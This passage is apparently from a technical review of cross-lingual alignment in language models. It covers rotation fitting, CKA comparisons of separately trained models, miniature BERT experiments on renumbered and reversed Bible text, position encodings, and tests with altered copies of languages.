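Here tr means the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A rotation doesn't change lengths, so ‖WX‖ equals ‖X‖ and only the last term depends on W. A standard factorisation, the singular value decomposition, writes YXᵀ as UΣVᵀ, where U and V are rotations or reflections and Σ has non-negative numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The trace then becomes tr(UᵀWVΣ). Since UᵀWV is also a rotation or reflection, none of its diagonal entries can exceed 1, and the trace is largest when all of them equal 1. This happens when

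W* = UVᵀ.

A rotation preserves every distance and angle, so it can't create a resemblance between two layouts that isn't already there. But fitting a rotation requires translated examples. Wu and colleagues used a bilingual dictionary for words and 10,000 translated sentence pairs from XNLI for sentences.

The rotations worked well on new material. When Wu and colleagues fitted BERT's word embeddings and those of fastText, an established set, in the same way, BERT's matched slightly better across languages. The sentence rotations also found many translations in a separate collection of sentences, Tatoeba, although a system trained on millions of translated pairs did better, scoring over 95%. Wu and colleagues could also train a parser or a name recogniser on the English model's representations and use it on rotated representations from another model, such as the Chinese one. This usually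 worked less well than using a bilingual model, and the gap was wider for name recognition than for parsing.

They also compared the models without fitting a rotation, using centered kernel alignment (CKA). CKA tabulates how similar each sentence is to every other sentence in one model, does the same for the translations in the other model, and scores how well the two tables agree, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Separate models scored only slightly below bilingual ones, and well-trained pairs scored higher than pairs in which the non-English model had random parameters. The advantage of the bilingual models shrank as the languages became more distant, so sharing a network added little similarity for distant pairs.

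Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, made the same kind of comparison with autoregressive models from the Goldfish family, each trained on a single language. The main models had 125 million parameters and about 1 GB of training text each. Across 36 language pairs drawn from nine languages, CKA averaged 0.78 for translated sentences and 0.17 when the sentences were shuffled. The researchers then fitted rotations from one model's space to another's on about 4,000 sentence pairs, and used them to search for the translations of about 1,000 other sentences. The nearest sentence was the correct translation 88.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% without the rotation. A more flexible map, which could also stretch the space, found only 81.4%.

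Another experiment tested whether one model could use another model's representations. Zhou and colleagues gave the English model the prompt "The capital of France is", copied its representation of "France", rotated it, and substituted it for the representation of a different country in a German prompt. They did this for 870 pairs of countries. In 85% of cases, the substitution raised the probability that the German model gave to the capital of the country in the English prompt, such as Paris. Random numbers raised it about half the time, and representations copied from the German model itself raised it 98% of the time. Success rates for four other languages were between 66% and 85%.

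Zhou and colleagues describe this as flipping the German model's prediction, but their measure only requires Paris to become more probable, not to become the model's answer. They also chose the starting layer for the replacement by looking at where it worked best. Still, a rotation fitted on whole sentences carried information about particular countries into a model trained separately on another language, which a similarity score could not establish.

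### Why separate models are strong evidence

Similarities between separate models are the strongest evidence that languages don't need anchors or code-switching to end up with similar representations. When an experimenter removes links between the languages in a bilingual model, a sceptic can always propose one that remains, such as a special marker or a random replacement word. Such links act through shared parameters, so they can't explain similarities between two models that have none in common.

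A supposedly monolingual French model would really be bilingual if its training corpus contained a lot of English. Zhou and colleagues checked 5,000 lines from each training corpus. In the eight languages they compared with English, at most 0.1% of the lines were identifiably English. That would be roughly 1 MB in a 1 GB corpus, which is too little to explain the results.

Similar architecture is a more serious possibility, because all the main Goldfish models have the same design. Zhou and colleagues therefore compared five models of around a billion parameters from different research groups, in English, Chinese, Portuguese, Polish and Italian. CKA averaged 0.71 for translations and 0.18 for shuffled pairs. So the similarity doesn't depend on one group's settings. But all five models were transformers trained to predict the next token, and very different kinds of model might be less similar.

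None of these checks rules out comparable text. The audit looked for lines in the wrong language, so it wouldn't show whether the French corpus covered the same events as the English one or contained translations of the same documents. Wu and colleagues trained all their separate models on Wikipedia.

The effect also weakens with distance between languages. CKA was 0.82 for English and German but 0.64 for Chinese and Arabic, and the best predictor of CKA across the 36 pairs was how much the grammars differed (a rank correlation of −0.64). Resemblance between languages predicts this pattern, but world structure alone doesn't, because the world is the same for speakers of every language. Relatedness or geography could again explain the apparent effect of grammar, and Zhou and colleagues didn't try to separate these influences.

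### Matching two languages without a dictionary

The translated sentences used to fit a rotation did not influence how the models trained, but researchers relied on them to know which points to match. Finding the match from the two layouts alone would be stronger evidence of similar structure.

A toy example shows how that could work. Suppose a language has only four words, "rain", "river", "trout" and "salmon", and we count the sentences that contain each pair.

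| | rain | river | trout | salmon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rain | – | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| river | 9 | – | 7 | 5 |
| trout | 1 | 7 | – | 4 |
| salmon | 3 | 5 | 4 | – |

A second language has the words "bo", "ke", "lu" and "ta", and nobody has a dictionary for it. Its counts are as follows.

| | bo | ke | lu | ta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bo | – | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| ke | 5 | – | 9 | 7 |
| lu | 3 | 9 | – | 1 |
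| ta | 4 | 7 | 1 | – |

The largest count in English is 9, for "rain" and "river", and the largest in the second language is also 9, for "ke" and "lu". The next largest in each is 7, for "river" and "trout" in English and "ke" and "ta" in the second language. "River" is in both English pairs and "ke" is in both of the others, so "ke" means river. Then "lu" means rain and "ta" means trout, which leaves "bo" for salmon. The other four counts also match, and none of the other 23 ways of pairing the words would make all six match.

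A computer can score a pairing by multiplying each count in the first table by the corresponding count in the second and adding up the products. The correct pairing scores 81 + 1 + 9 + 49 + 25 + 16 = 181. Swapping the two fish gives 173.

Suppose that people write about trout and salmon in the same way. Each word appears with "rain" twice and with "river" six times, and "ta" and "bo" have the same counts with "lu" and "ke". The words for rain and river are still easy to identify. But "ta" could be trout and "bo" salmon, or the reverse, and both pairings score 177. More text of the same kind wouldn't settle the question, though a single dictionary entry would. Real languages have many groups of nearly interchangeable words, such as the days of the week, and a small difference between two corpora can cause these words to be paired incorrectly.

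The method also relies on speakers of both languages writing about similar things. If speakers of the second language wrote about salmon only in recipes, "bo" might rarely appear with "ke", and the highest-scoring pairing could be wrong.

### From word lists to whole passages

Researchers worked on this problem for years before BERT, using word embeddings trained separately for each language. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues noticed that the embeddings of different languages had similar layouts. They used a bilingual dictionary to fit a map between two languages' embeddings, and the map also worked for words outside the dictionary. By 2017 Mikel Artetxe and colleagues could start from a tiny dictionary, such as one containing only numbers.

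Alexis Conneau, Guillaume Lample and colleagues did without a dictionary the same year. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes their method, in which one network learns to identify which language an embedding came from while a program adjusts the map until the network no longer can. A later method from Artetxe and colleagues is closer to the toy example. For each word, it lists the similarities to all other words in the same language, from highest to lowest, and then pairs words with similar lists. In the first pair of tables above, "river" has the list 9, 7, 5, and "ke" is the only word in the other language with that list.

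In *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (2018), Anders Søgaard, Sebastian Ruder and Ivan Vulić found that the layouts of different languages were less alike than people had assumed. Conneau and colleagues' method did much worse when the two corpora came from different domains, when the embeddings came from different algorithms, and for some languages with complex word forms. Starting from words that both languages spell identically made the matching more reliable.

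That remedy uses identically spelled words as anchors again, but only to find the match after training, so they don't explain why the layouts are similar. Still, some successes that look independent of any tie between the languages did depend on such words. In *On the Cross-lingual Transferability of Monolingual Representations*, Artetxe, Ruder and Yogatama (2019) tested a BERT model built on top of matched word embeddings. Its accuracy on Chinese XNLI was 60.2% when the matching started from identical words and 55.7% when it started from lists of similarities.

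Recent work has returned to the problem using text encoders, which represent whole passages instead of single words. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced vec2vec in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. It learns to translate one encoder's representations into another's without any matched examples. They trained it on a million passages represented by one encoder and a different million represented by the other. It picked the correct counterpart from 8,192 candidates between 82% and 100% of the time, depending on the encoders. But training was unreliable. For one pair of unrelated encoders, only 3 of 15 runs reached 80% accuracy.

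A simpler successor uses much the same calculation as the toy example. Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, sorts each encoder's passages into 20 clusters, tabulates how similar the clusters are to each other, and looks for the pairing π that maximises

Σᵢⱼ Sᴬ(i, j) · Sᴮ(π(i), π(j)),

where Sᴬ and Sᴮ are the two tables. There are more than two quintillion ways to pair 20 clusters, so the program searches approximately and repeats the process many times. It then fits a Procrustes rotation to the rough matches and refines it. Dar reports accuracy of 96% to 100% after less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor.

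These results show that a similar layout can be enough to determine the match without help from spelling, but not that this would work between English and Chinese. Jha and colleagues, like Dar, took all their training passages from one English dataset of questions and Wikipedia answers, so the two encoders were given different passages that were about as comparable as text can be. When Jha and colleagues tried vec2vec on medical records, accuracy for some encoders fell to 1%.

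*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect such matches. It proves that models trained separately on different kinds of data learn the same representation, up to a rotation, if the data present the same world and the training examples relate the same states of that world. English and Fake-English nearly meet these conditions, but the Wikipedias of two real languages meet them only roughly.

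### An English network with foreign words

Artetxe, Ruder and Yogatama used a network's own training to do the matching. They trained a BERT model on English alone and froze its layers. They then gave it a separate list of tokens for a second language and trained only the embeddings of those tokens, from scratch, on that language's Wikipedia. To predict hidden Spanish words, for instance, the training had to move each Spanish token's embedding to a position where the frozen English layers could use it. Finally, they put the English embeddings back, fine-tuned the model on English examples, and swapped in the Spanish embeddings for the test.

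The simplest version averaged 67.8% on XNLI across 15 languages. The average rose to 70.0% when the researchers gave each language its own position embeddings and added random noise during fine-tuning. Bilingual models trained on both languages together, with disjoint vocabularies, averaged 71.1%. The scores for Chinese were 66.9%, 70.6% and 72.5%, respectively.

Artetxe and colleagues worried that XNLI might be too easy, because a model can solve some of it by matching words, so they had professional translators translate 1,190 questions and the paragraphs containing the answers into ten languages. On these questions the simplest version scored 61.1 and the bilingual models 67.0. Training small extra layers for each new language raised the simplest version's score to 66.8, which almost closed the gap. The English layers evidently work well for other languages, but not perfectly. Tests of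 the representations suggested that knowledge of word meaning carried over better than knowledge of grammar.

This experiment is especially informative because the layers were fixed before training on Spanish began, so joint training can't have prepared them for a second language. The two languages shared special markers but no ordinary tokens, and the matching used no dictionary or translated sentences.

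The method is unreliable, though. With separate position embeddings, training sometimes failed for Greek, Thai and Swahili, so Artetxe and colleagues ran it three times for those languages and kept the best result. They also note that Ke Tran, at about the same time, got poor results when new embeddings started from random values. *Embedding structure matters* (2023) found that the same method does badly when the original model is multilingual, probably because such a model keeps different languages or scripts in different regions, so random new embeddings have no single layout to fit into. Artetxe and colleagues also again used Wikipedia text for every language, so comparable text remains a possible explanation here too.

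### Similar layouts and common coordinates

Artetxe and colleagues froze layers, which forced the new language into English coordinates, and Wu and colleagues used translations to find their rotations. An ordinary multilingual model uses neither method, but a classifier fine-tuned in English still works in Chinese. This requires the two languages to use the same internal directions for the same information. Similar layouts aren't enough, because one could be rotated relative to the other.

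Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied this difference with artificial languages in *A theory of platonic representations in language models*. A program builds each sentence as a tree, starting from an abstract symbol and expanding it level by level into tokens. Two languages share rules at the upper levels, which stand for meaning, but have different rules and tokens at the lower levels. The researchers could also mix the languages by replacing small branches of a sentence with their equivalents in the other language at a chosen rate ε.

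Small GPT-style models trained separately on the two languages developed similar layouts, and so did a single model trained on both. Doshi and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read one of the abstract symbols from the single model's representations of the first language, and tested it on the second. The classifier worked when the model had been trained on enough mixed sentences, but largely failed when it had seen none, however much data it was trained on.

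If this were true of all language models, mixed text would be essential for transfer, even though separate models develop similar layouts without it. But the bilingual BERT models of Wu and colleagues transferred without mixed text. They scored 60.8% in Chinese, far above chance, even with separate embeddings and output layers and no Chinese document that could connect the two vocabularies. The difference may lie in the type of model, as Kallini and colleagues' results also suggest. It may also lie in the artificial languages, which have only 16 symbols at each level and lack most of the detail that could help a model line up two real languages.

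Doshi and colleagues also found that the amount of training data needed for common coordinates was inversely proportional to the mixing rate ε, so a model with a hundred times as much text would need only a hundredth of the mixing rate. If anything like this holds for natural language, the small share of mixed text on the web could matter a great deal to a large autoregressive model. It could put the English and Chinese layouts into common coordinates, though it would not explain why the layouts are similar.

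## A miniature Bible corpus in English and a renumbered copy

Training a full-size BERT on a few gigabytes of Wikipedia takes days on one graphics card, so researchers can try only a few variations. Dufter and Schütze shrank the experiment until one model trained in less than 40 minutes. They could then train each variation five times, from different random starting values, and remove the remaining links between two languages one by one.

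Their training text was an easy-to-read English New Testament with about 17,000 sentences and 228,000 words. They split it into tokens using a vocabulary of 2,048, then made a second language by adding 2,048 to every token number. For example, token 195 in English is token 2,243 in the copy. They changed the numbers after splitting the text, so both versions of a sentence always split in the same way. This was not guaranteed with K and colleagues' Fake-English.

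The model had 12 layers, like BERT, but only one attention head per layer instead of 12, and it represented each token with 64 numbers instead of 768. It had about a million parameters, compared with 178 million in multilingual BERT.

### A score with known answers

To test alignment between real languages, someone must decide which translations count as correct. English "you" can be "tu" or "vous" in French, and a dictionary may list only one. In the renumbered copy, every token has exactly one counterpart and every sentence has one perfect translation, so the right answers are known in advance.

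Dufter and Schütze used two tests. For word translation, they ran each token through the model by itself and looked for the most similar token in the other language. For sentence retrieval, they averaged the token representations in each sentence and looked for the most similar sentence among 10,000. These sentences came from the Old Testament in the King James translation, which was not in the training text.

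They ran both tests in both directions, first at layer 0, before the model has used any context, and again at layer 8. If τ is the share of words translated correctly and ρ the share of sentences retrieved correctly, the multilinguality score is

μ = ¼ (τ₀ + τ₈ + ρ₀ + ρ₈).

The ordinary model scored ¼ (.88 + .79 + .16 + .97) = .70. Guessing would score almost zero, since it would find the right word one time in 2,048 and the right sentence one time in 10,000.

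They left a third test out of the score because it was too easy. The model had to match each word in a sentence to its counterpart in the translation, which was always in the same position. Even an untrained model scored .97.

The score compares the two languages' representations directly, without first looking for a rotation as Wu and colleagues did with their separate models. A score of zero therefore means the two languages don't use common coordinates, but their layouts could still be similar. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (Gaber, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) found this in larger GPT-style models trained on two copies of English, where a linear map could line up much of the two sets of embeddings, but matching tokens were not close together without it.

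### Three ties that renumbering leaves in place

Renumbering removes every ordinary token the two languages have in common, but BERT still treats them alike in three other ways.

The first is its special markers, such as the one that stands for a hidden word. They are the same in both languages and extremely frequent, so they could act as anchors.

BERT also adds a position embedding to each token, and the one for position 5 is the same in both languages. The marker for hidden words is shared too, so a hidden fifth word enters the network as the same numbers in English and in the copy, and only the words around it differ.

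The last tie between the two languages is the random replacement of tokens. Training selects 15% of the tokens for the model to restore and replaces a tenth of these with random tokens. About half of the replacements come from the other language, so roughly one token in 130 is a random foreign one.

K and colleagues had tested only one marker, and Wu and colleagues had changed several things at once. Dufter and Schütze removed each link between the two languages separately and then in every combination.

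| Ties removed | Multilinguality score |
|---|---|
| None | .70 |
| Random replacement | .68 |
| Special markers | .66 |
| Special markers and random replacement | .68 |
| Positions | .30 |
| Positions and random replacement | .30 |
| Positions and special markers | .20 |
| All three | .12 |

Shared positions matter most. Removing the other two ties makes almost no difference while the languages share positions, but once they don't, removing both lowers the score from .30 to .12. An experimenter who tested only the markers would have concluded they were irrelevant.

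The models without these ties still predicted the text well. All eight versions had a perplexity between 8 and 10 on the training text, which means they were about as uncertain as if they were choosing among eight to ten equally likely tokens. So worse prediction does not explain the drop in scores.

However, the .12 is an average over very different runs. Word translation at layer 0 averaged .18 with a standard deviation of .22, so at least one of the five runs must have done much better than the others. Removing the ties seems to have made alignment unreliable but not impossible.

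This corpus probably also exaggerates the importance of positions. Each English sentence has a copy with the matching word in every position, so matching words occur equally often at each position in the two languages. Two natural languages match much less closely. *Position Information in Transformers* (2021), a survey by Dufter, Martin Schmitt and Schütze, reports that separate positions even helped most of the languages that Artetxe and colleagues added to their English model.

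### A model too large for its text

Dufter and Schütze suspected that a model aligns languages because it lacks the space to learn each one separately. To test this, they trained a model with 88 million parameters on the same New Testament. It scored .58 with all three ties in place, .01 with separate positions and .00 with all three ties removed. Training the version without ties for two and a half times as long did not raise its score.

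They concluded that shared markers, shared positions, random replacement and limited size are together necessary for BERT to align languages. The results support only the narrower claim that removing all four was enough to eliminate alignment here. In the large model, separate positions alone nearly eliminated it. The small model kept some alignment without any of the first three factors, and the large model kept most of it with all three. The researchers also used a learning rate 20 times lower for the large model, so the two models differed in more than size.

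The timing of alignment gives some support to the idea about space. In both models, the score rose late in training, when predictions were improving only slowly. In the large model, most of the rise came after the model had begun to overfit, getting better at the training text but worse at new text.

"Too large" here means too large for the amount of training text. Counting both copies, the large model had about 190 parameters for every word of text, and the small one had about two. Gaber and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on about 140 billion tokens, or 20 tokens for every parameter. A typical large language model therefore has fewer parameters relative to its training text than even the miniature BERT.

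### Reading one copy backwards

K and colleagues had shuffled words at random, but Dufter and Schütze reversed every sentence in the copy, so that "He ate wild honey." became ". honey wild ate He" in renumbered tokens. Reversal keeps every sequence of neighbouring words together in the opposite order, so "wild" is still between "ate" and "honey". The two languages also still describe the same events in equivalent words.

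The score nevertheless fell from .70 to .01. The model predicted the training text about as well as the ordinary model did, with a perplexity of 11 compared with 9, so it had learned both languages but had not connected them. Backward text is not harder to learn in general, either. *Reverse Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) found that models trained from scratch predicted reversed text about as well as normal text, including in German, Korean and Arabic.

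Dufter and Schütze's explanation is that BERT numbers positions from the start of the text. In a sentence of n tokens, reversal moves the token at position p to position

n + 1 − p.

The first word of a 7-token sentence moves to position 7, and the first word of a 20-token sentence moves to position 20, so no single position in the copy corresponds to position 1 in English. Giving the copy its own position embeddings doesn't solve this, because its position 7 would have to represent the first English position in the 7-token sentence and the fourteenth in the 20-token sentence.

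The position embeddings fit this explanation. In a model with separate positions and normal word order, the embeddings for the same position in the two languages became similar, at least for positions that occurred often. They did not become similar in a model with a reversed copy, but that model also lacked the other two ties, so reversal may not account for the whole difference.

The distance between two tokens behaves more simply. If they start at positions i and j, then after reversal the distance from the first to the second is

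(n + 1 − j) − (n + 1 − i) = −(j − i).

The length of the sentence no longer matters, and only the direction has changed. Dufter and Schütze therefore suggested that relative positions, which represent how far apart two tokens are, might work better for languages with very different word orders.

Relative positions might not be enough, though, because the reversed word order could be an obstacle however the model represents positions. An attention head that attends to the word on the left in English would have to attend to the word on the right in the copy, and the miniature model has only one head per layer.

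### Relative and rotary positions

Ravishankar and Søgaard (2021), in *The Impact of Positional Encodings on Multilingual Compression*, tested the suggestion with the same kind of miniature BERT and six ways of representing position. They replaced the reversed copy with seven copies that imitate the word order of Arabic, Basque, Finnish, French, German, Hindi and Swedish. A program made each copy by rearranging the words attached to each noun and verb. In the Hindi-order copy, for example, a verse about the generations from Abraham to David ends "David to Abraham from fourteen generations were".

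The three relative position methods made the model better at predicting the text than BERT's usual positions did, but less multilingual. On the Bible text, the average multilinguality score was .32 with the usual positions and between .18 and .25 with the relative methods. On sentences from Wikipedia, it was .69 with the usual positions and between .53 and .55 with the relative methods.

The best method overall, by a small margin, was the one in the original transformer, which represents positions with sine and cosine waves. For a wave with frequency ω, the value k places after position t is

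sin ω(t + k) = sin ωt · cos ωk + cos ωt · sin ωk.

The weights cos ωk and sin ωk depend only on k, so the same calculation moves k places along from any starting point. Ravishankar and Søgaard think this regularity helps a model align languages with different word orders. In support, they found that BERT's learned positions came to resemble such waves when it was trained on two languages. Their explanation of why relative positions do worse, even though these give distances directly, is more speculative.

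They also trained full-size models on English, German and Hindi. A newer method that treats words and positions separately gave the best XNLI accuracy in English but worse transfer to German and, to a lesser extent, to Hindi. That method numbered positions from the start, so it was not a full-size test of relative positions. Dufter and Schütze suggested relative positions for a complete mirror image, and none of the copies was one, so relative positions could still help in that case.

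Relative positions did help in an earlier study of parsers, which work out the grammatical structure of sentences. *On Difficulties of Cross-Lingual Transfer with Order Differences* (2018) found that a parser transferred best to other languages when it represented the distance between words but not the direction. Reversing a sentence leaves those distances unchanged. However, the study measured how well a parser transfers to a new language, not whether a language model aligns two languages during its original training.

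Many recent models use rotary positions, which rotate parts of each token's representation by an angle that grows with its position. When attention compares two tokens, the result depends on how far apart they are and which comes first. Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, trained GPT-style models with rotary positions on renumbered copies of English web text, and the models learned the copies largely separately. This doesn't isolate the effect of positions, because the training also differed: these models predicted the next token, with no hidden words or random replacements. All the copies were in normal order, so the experiment doesn't show how a model with rotary positions would handle a reversed one.

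### Half the New Testament each

In most of the miniature experiments, every English sentence had a counterpart in the copy. Dufter and Schütze removed the counterparts by using the first half of the corpus for English and the second half for the copy. They trained for twice as many passes to make up for having half the text. The score fell from .70 to .25, and to .07 when the languages also had separate positions.

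The model never processed a sentence and its counterpart together, so the counterparts probably helped by making the statistics of the two languages identical. Suppose "fig" and "tree" occur together in eight sentences. If both languages have the full text, the copies of these words also occur together in eight sentences. If the text is split between the languages, the pair might occur seven times in one and once in the other, which makes the words harder to match with their copies.

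If such accidents are the main problem, more text should reduce it. A count that averages 4 typically varies by about 2, or 50%, from one sample to another. In a corpus a thousand times larger, the same count would average 4,000 and vary by about 63, or less than 2%. Consistent with this, Zhou and colleagues found that the representations of their single-language models, which were trained on non-parallel text, became easier to align as the training data grew.

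But besides removing the counterparts, the split halved the amount of text in each language. The model learned each language less well, with perplexity rising from 9 to 14 on the training text and from 217 to 383 on the Old Testament. The two languages probably also differed in subject matter. If the books were in their usual order, English had mostly the Gospels, which are stories about Jesus, while the copy had mostly the history of the early church, letters and Revelation. A useful control would have given both languages the same half, reducing the amount of text but keeping the counterparts.

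Gaber and colleagues made a similar comparison with much more text. They inserted invented facts into one copy of English and tested whether a GPT-style model transferred them to the other. It made little difference whether the two copies otherwise had identical text. But almost nothing carried over in either case, so the result doesn't show that parallel text is unimportant when a model does align its languages.

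### Reversed German

Dufter and Schütze checked some of their results on real languages by training full-size BERT models on English, German and Hindi Wikipedia. Each language had its own list of 20,000 tokens. They fine-tuned the models on English XNLI and averaged the accuracy over three runs.

| Version | English | German | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | .75 | .57 | .45 |
| German reversed | .75 | .41 | .46 |
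| All three ties removed | .74 | .37 | .38 |
| Some hidden words replaced with likely translations | .74 | .61 | .54 |

Reversing German removed about two thirds of the model's margin over guessing in German but had no clear effect on English or Hindi. This rules out general damage to the model, which was a problem with K and colleagues' shuffling experiment. But it doesn't show how well the model handled German. If the German test sentences were in normal order, some of the loss would come from testing the model on a kind of text it had never seen.

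German still scored above chance on XNLI after the reversal, whereas alignment in the miniature had almost disappeared. XNLI is an easier test to do well on, so although the two results show an effect in the same direction, we can't tell from them whether it was equally large.

Removing the three ties lowered scores in both German and Hindi to near chance. Wu and colleagues had removed much the same links, yet their models still scored far above chance. The amount of training may be one reason. Even Dufter and Schütze's ordinary model scored only .57 in German, compared with about .70 for multilingual BERT, which trained for longer on much more text. Alignment came late in the miniature model, so the ties may partly determine how soon it appears. But the amount of training can't be the whole explanation, because extra training didn't help the oversized version of the miniature model at all.

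For the last row of the table, Dufter and Schütze added a link between the languages instead of removing one. They aligned separate word embeddings for the languages without a dictionary, then replaced 30% of the words the model had to restore with words of roughly the same meaning from another language. This raised the score for German by 4 points and for Hindi by 9, whereas random foreign words by themselves had made little difference in the miniature.

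They also compared multilingual BERT's XNLI scores in 14 languages with how closely each language follows English word order. The correlation was .46. Including English raises it to .64, but English matches its own order perfectly and needs no transfer, so the lower figure is more informative. There were large exceptions, such as Turkish, which had the order least like English but scored 11 points higher than Swahili, whose order is much closer.

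### From two copies to two languages

Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation* that experiments with copies give a rough upper limit on what to expect from natural languages. On this view, Dufter and Schütze's negative results are more informative than their positive ones, because a model that can't connect two copies has little chance with English and French, while one that can might still fail with real languages.

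This argument works only if the model, the amount of text and the training stay the same. The miniature scored .12 without the three ties, but Wu and colleagues' models transferred between real languages without most of them. A small corpus and a short training run can evidently make a tie look more important than it is. Completely reversing the word order also almost eliminated alignment in the miniature, but Ravishankar and Søgaard's more realistic orders left scores between .59 and .76 on Wikipedia text with BERT's usual positions. Transfer in larger models barely changed when Chai and colleagues moved English verbs after their objects.

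Results also differ with other artificial languages. *mOthello* (2024) trained models on pairs of artificial languages based on the board game Othello and found no strong alignment. Models trained on 20 of these languages aligned some groups but not others. So not every small model reaches Dufter and Schütze's .70 when two languages have the same underlying structure.

The reversal result is still a problem for a simple version of the world-structure explanation. The model learned both texts, but the fact that they described exactly the same events with equivalent words was not enough to make it represent them in common coordinates. The layouts may still have been similar, which the score could not detect.

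The copies also avoid one of the main difficulties of natural languages, because every token has exactly one counterpart. Even Ravishankar and Søgaard's reordered copies kept English word endings, and each token was exactly as common as its counterpart. German has several forms of "the", depending on gender and case, and each is less common than the English word. The miniature cannot show how a model would match those forms to "the".

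## Four languages paired with altered copies of themselves

Dufter and Schütze's miniature experiments used one small English text and measured how well it lined up with its copy inside the model. *When is BERT Multilingual?* (Deshpande, Talukdar and Narasimhan, 2021) used English, French, Hindi and Arabic, with about 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text for each, and measured transfer on ordinary tasks.

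Deshpande and colleagues made four altered copies of each language. In the reversed copy, every sentence runs backwards. In the shuffled copy, the tokens of each sentence are in a new random order. The third copy imitates another language's word order, as Ravishankar and Søgaard's copies did. English got French order, and the other three got English order, so "une table ronde" became "une ronde table". These three copies keep each word's original token and embedding. The fourth copy keeps the word order but gives every ordinary token a new number, as in the renumbered Bible, which they describe as a change of script.

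They trained an eight-layer masked model on each of the 16 pairs, fine-tuned it on the original language and tested it on the copy. They altered the test sentences in the same way as the training text, keeping each label with its word. K and colleagues, by contrast, had trained models on shuffled text but tested them on normal sentences.

### Two comparisons for each copy

A model may score low on a copy because the copy itself is difficult, not because transfer failed. For instance, names are harder to find in shuffled text, even for a model trained on many shuffled examples. Deshpande and colleagues therefore compared each transfer score with the same model's score after fine-tuning directly on the copy. They also tested a model trained only on the original language.

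On XNLI in reversed English, transfer scored 73.2%, direct training scored 76.6%, and the model trained only on normal English scored 61.7%. Transfer fell 3.4 points short of direct training, but training on both versions raised the score by 11.5 points over training only on normal English.

The table shows how far scores fell below those from direct training, averaged across the four languages. The figures in brackets are for the model trained without the copy.

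| Copy | XNLI | Names | Part-of-speech tagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| New script | −1.0 (−36.7) | −1.9 (−82.6) | −0.4 (−95.0) |
| Another language's word order | −0.9 (−1.1) | −14.6 (−16.6) | −4.4 (−7.6) |
| Shuffled | −3.6 (−8.6) | −26.3 (−35.4) | −11.2 (−25.2) |
| Reversed | −10.2 (−13.0) | −49.1 (−46.7) | −30.2 (−36.2) |

Changing only the script barely reduced transfer. The model that had never seen the new tokens could do almost nothing with them, so nearly all of this transfer came from training on the two versions together.

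The other rows are harder to interpret because the copies share all their tokens with the original. When the copy imitated another language's word order, the jointly trained model lost only 0.9 points on XNLI, but the model that wasn't trained on the copy lost only 1.1. That model had already been trained on all the words, so the 0.9-point loss is little evidence that joint training connected two languages. On names in reversed text, joint training didn't help on average.

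Shuffling looks less harmful than reversal partly because direct training also did worse on shuffled text. Direct training averaged 73.6 on names with shuffled text, compared with 87.0 with reversed text.

The averages also combine very different results from the four languages. Reversal lowered tagging scores by 0.7 points in English, 22.7 in French, 23.0 in Arabic and 74.5 in Hindi. In French, Arabic and Hindi, the bilingual model did no better, or only marginally better, than the model that had never seen reversed text. It isn't clear why English was so different.

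### A new script and a new order together

Some pairs of languages, such as English and Japanese, differ in both script and word order. To imitate this, Deshpande and colleagues made copies of English with both changed. The losses on tagging, relative to direct training, were as follows.

| | Same tokens | New tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Normal order | 0 | 0.5 |
| Reversed | 0.7 | 42.7 |

The top left entry is zero because that copy would simply be English. An experimenter who changed only the tokens would find a loss of 0.5 points and conclude that shared tokens don't matter. One who changed only the order would find a loss of 0.7 and conclude that order doesn't matter. If the two effects simply added up, making both changes would cost 1.2 points. The actual loss was 42.7, so the extra loss from combining them, which statisticians call the interaction, is

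42.7 − 0.7 − 0.5 + 0 = 41.5.

A plausible explanation is that the model can connect the two versions through either shared tokens or matching context. If "dog" is the same token in both, it has the same embedding from the start. If it has a new token in the copy, the model must learn the match from the surrounding words and their positions, which is easy when both versions have the same order. When the copy has new tokens and reversed order, the model has neither shared embeddings nor matching positions to use. Dufter and Schütze's reversed copy also had new tokens, so their near-zero score belongs with the bottom right entry.

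This qualifies K and colleagues' finding that token overlap has a negligible effect. They showed that models could do without shared tokens when the languages were similar enough in other ways, but not whether shared tokens matter when those similarities are weaker.

The size of the interaction depends heavily on the task and on how the order changes. The last column of the next table is the combined loss minus the separate losses, as in the calculation above.

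| Order of the English copy | Task | Loss, same tokens | Loss, new tokens | Extra loss from combining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed | XNLI | 3.4 | 19.2 | 13.7 |
| Reversed | Names | 44.5 | 51.5 | 4.7 |
| Reversed | Tagging | 0.7 | 42.7 | 41.5 |
| Shuffled | XNLI | 5.0 | 27.7 | 20.6 |
| Shuffled | Names | 28.5 | 46.3 | 15.5 |
| Shuffled | Tagging | 11.9 | 59.0 | 46.6 |
| French | XNLI | 1.8 | 5.7 | 1.8 |
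| French | Names | 7.8 | 14.2 | 4.1 |
| French | Tagging | 0.9 | 2.0 | 0.6 |

The interaction is small with French word order, the only realistic order here. It might be larger with an order further from English, such as that of Hindi, which usually puts the verb last. However, K and colleagues' disguise of English lowered the Hindi XNLI score by only half a point. This is useful evidence against a larger interaction, though English and Hindi share few word pieces, so there was little overlap to remove.

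Deshpande and colleagues conclude that losing shared tokens does significant harm when word orders differ, which is the realistic case. Their results support this for drastic changes of word order, but only weakly for realistic ones. They also compared copies that share every token with copies that share none, whereas natural languages share some words and have others that look alike but differ in meaning.

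Shared tokens do not always protect against a change of order. The combined experiments used only English, where reversal alone barely affected tagging. In Hindi, reversal alone removed most of the score, so combining it with another change could not have lowered the score much further.

Shared tokens also help because words usually keep their labels across the two versions, so part of the gap between the two columns does not reflect better alignment. The model that had never been trained on reversed English still scored 70.8 on tagging it, presumably because "dog" is usually a noun wherever it appears.

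### The same sentences, the same source and different sources

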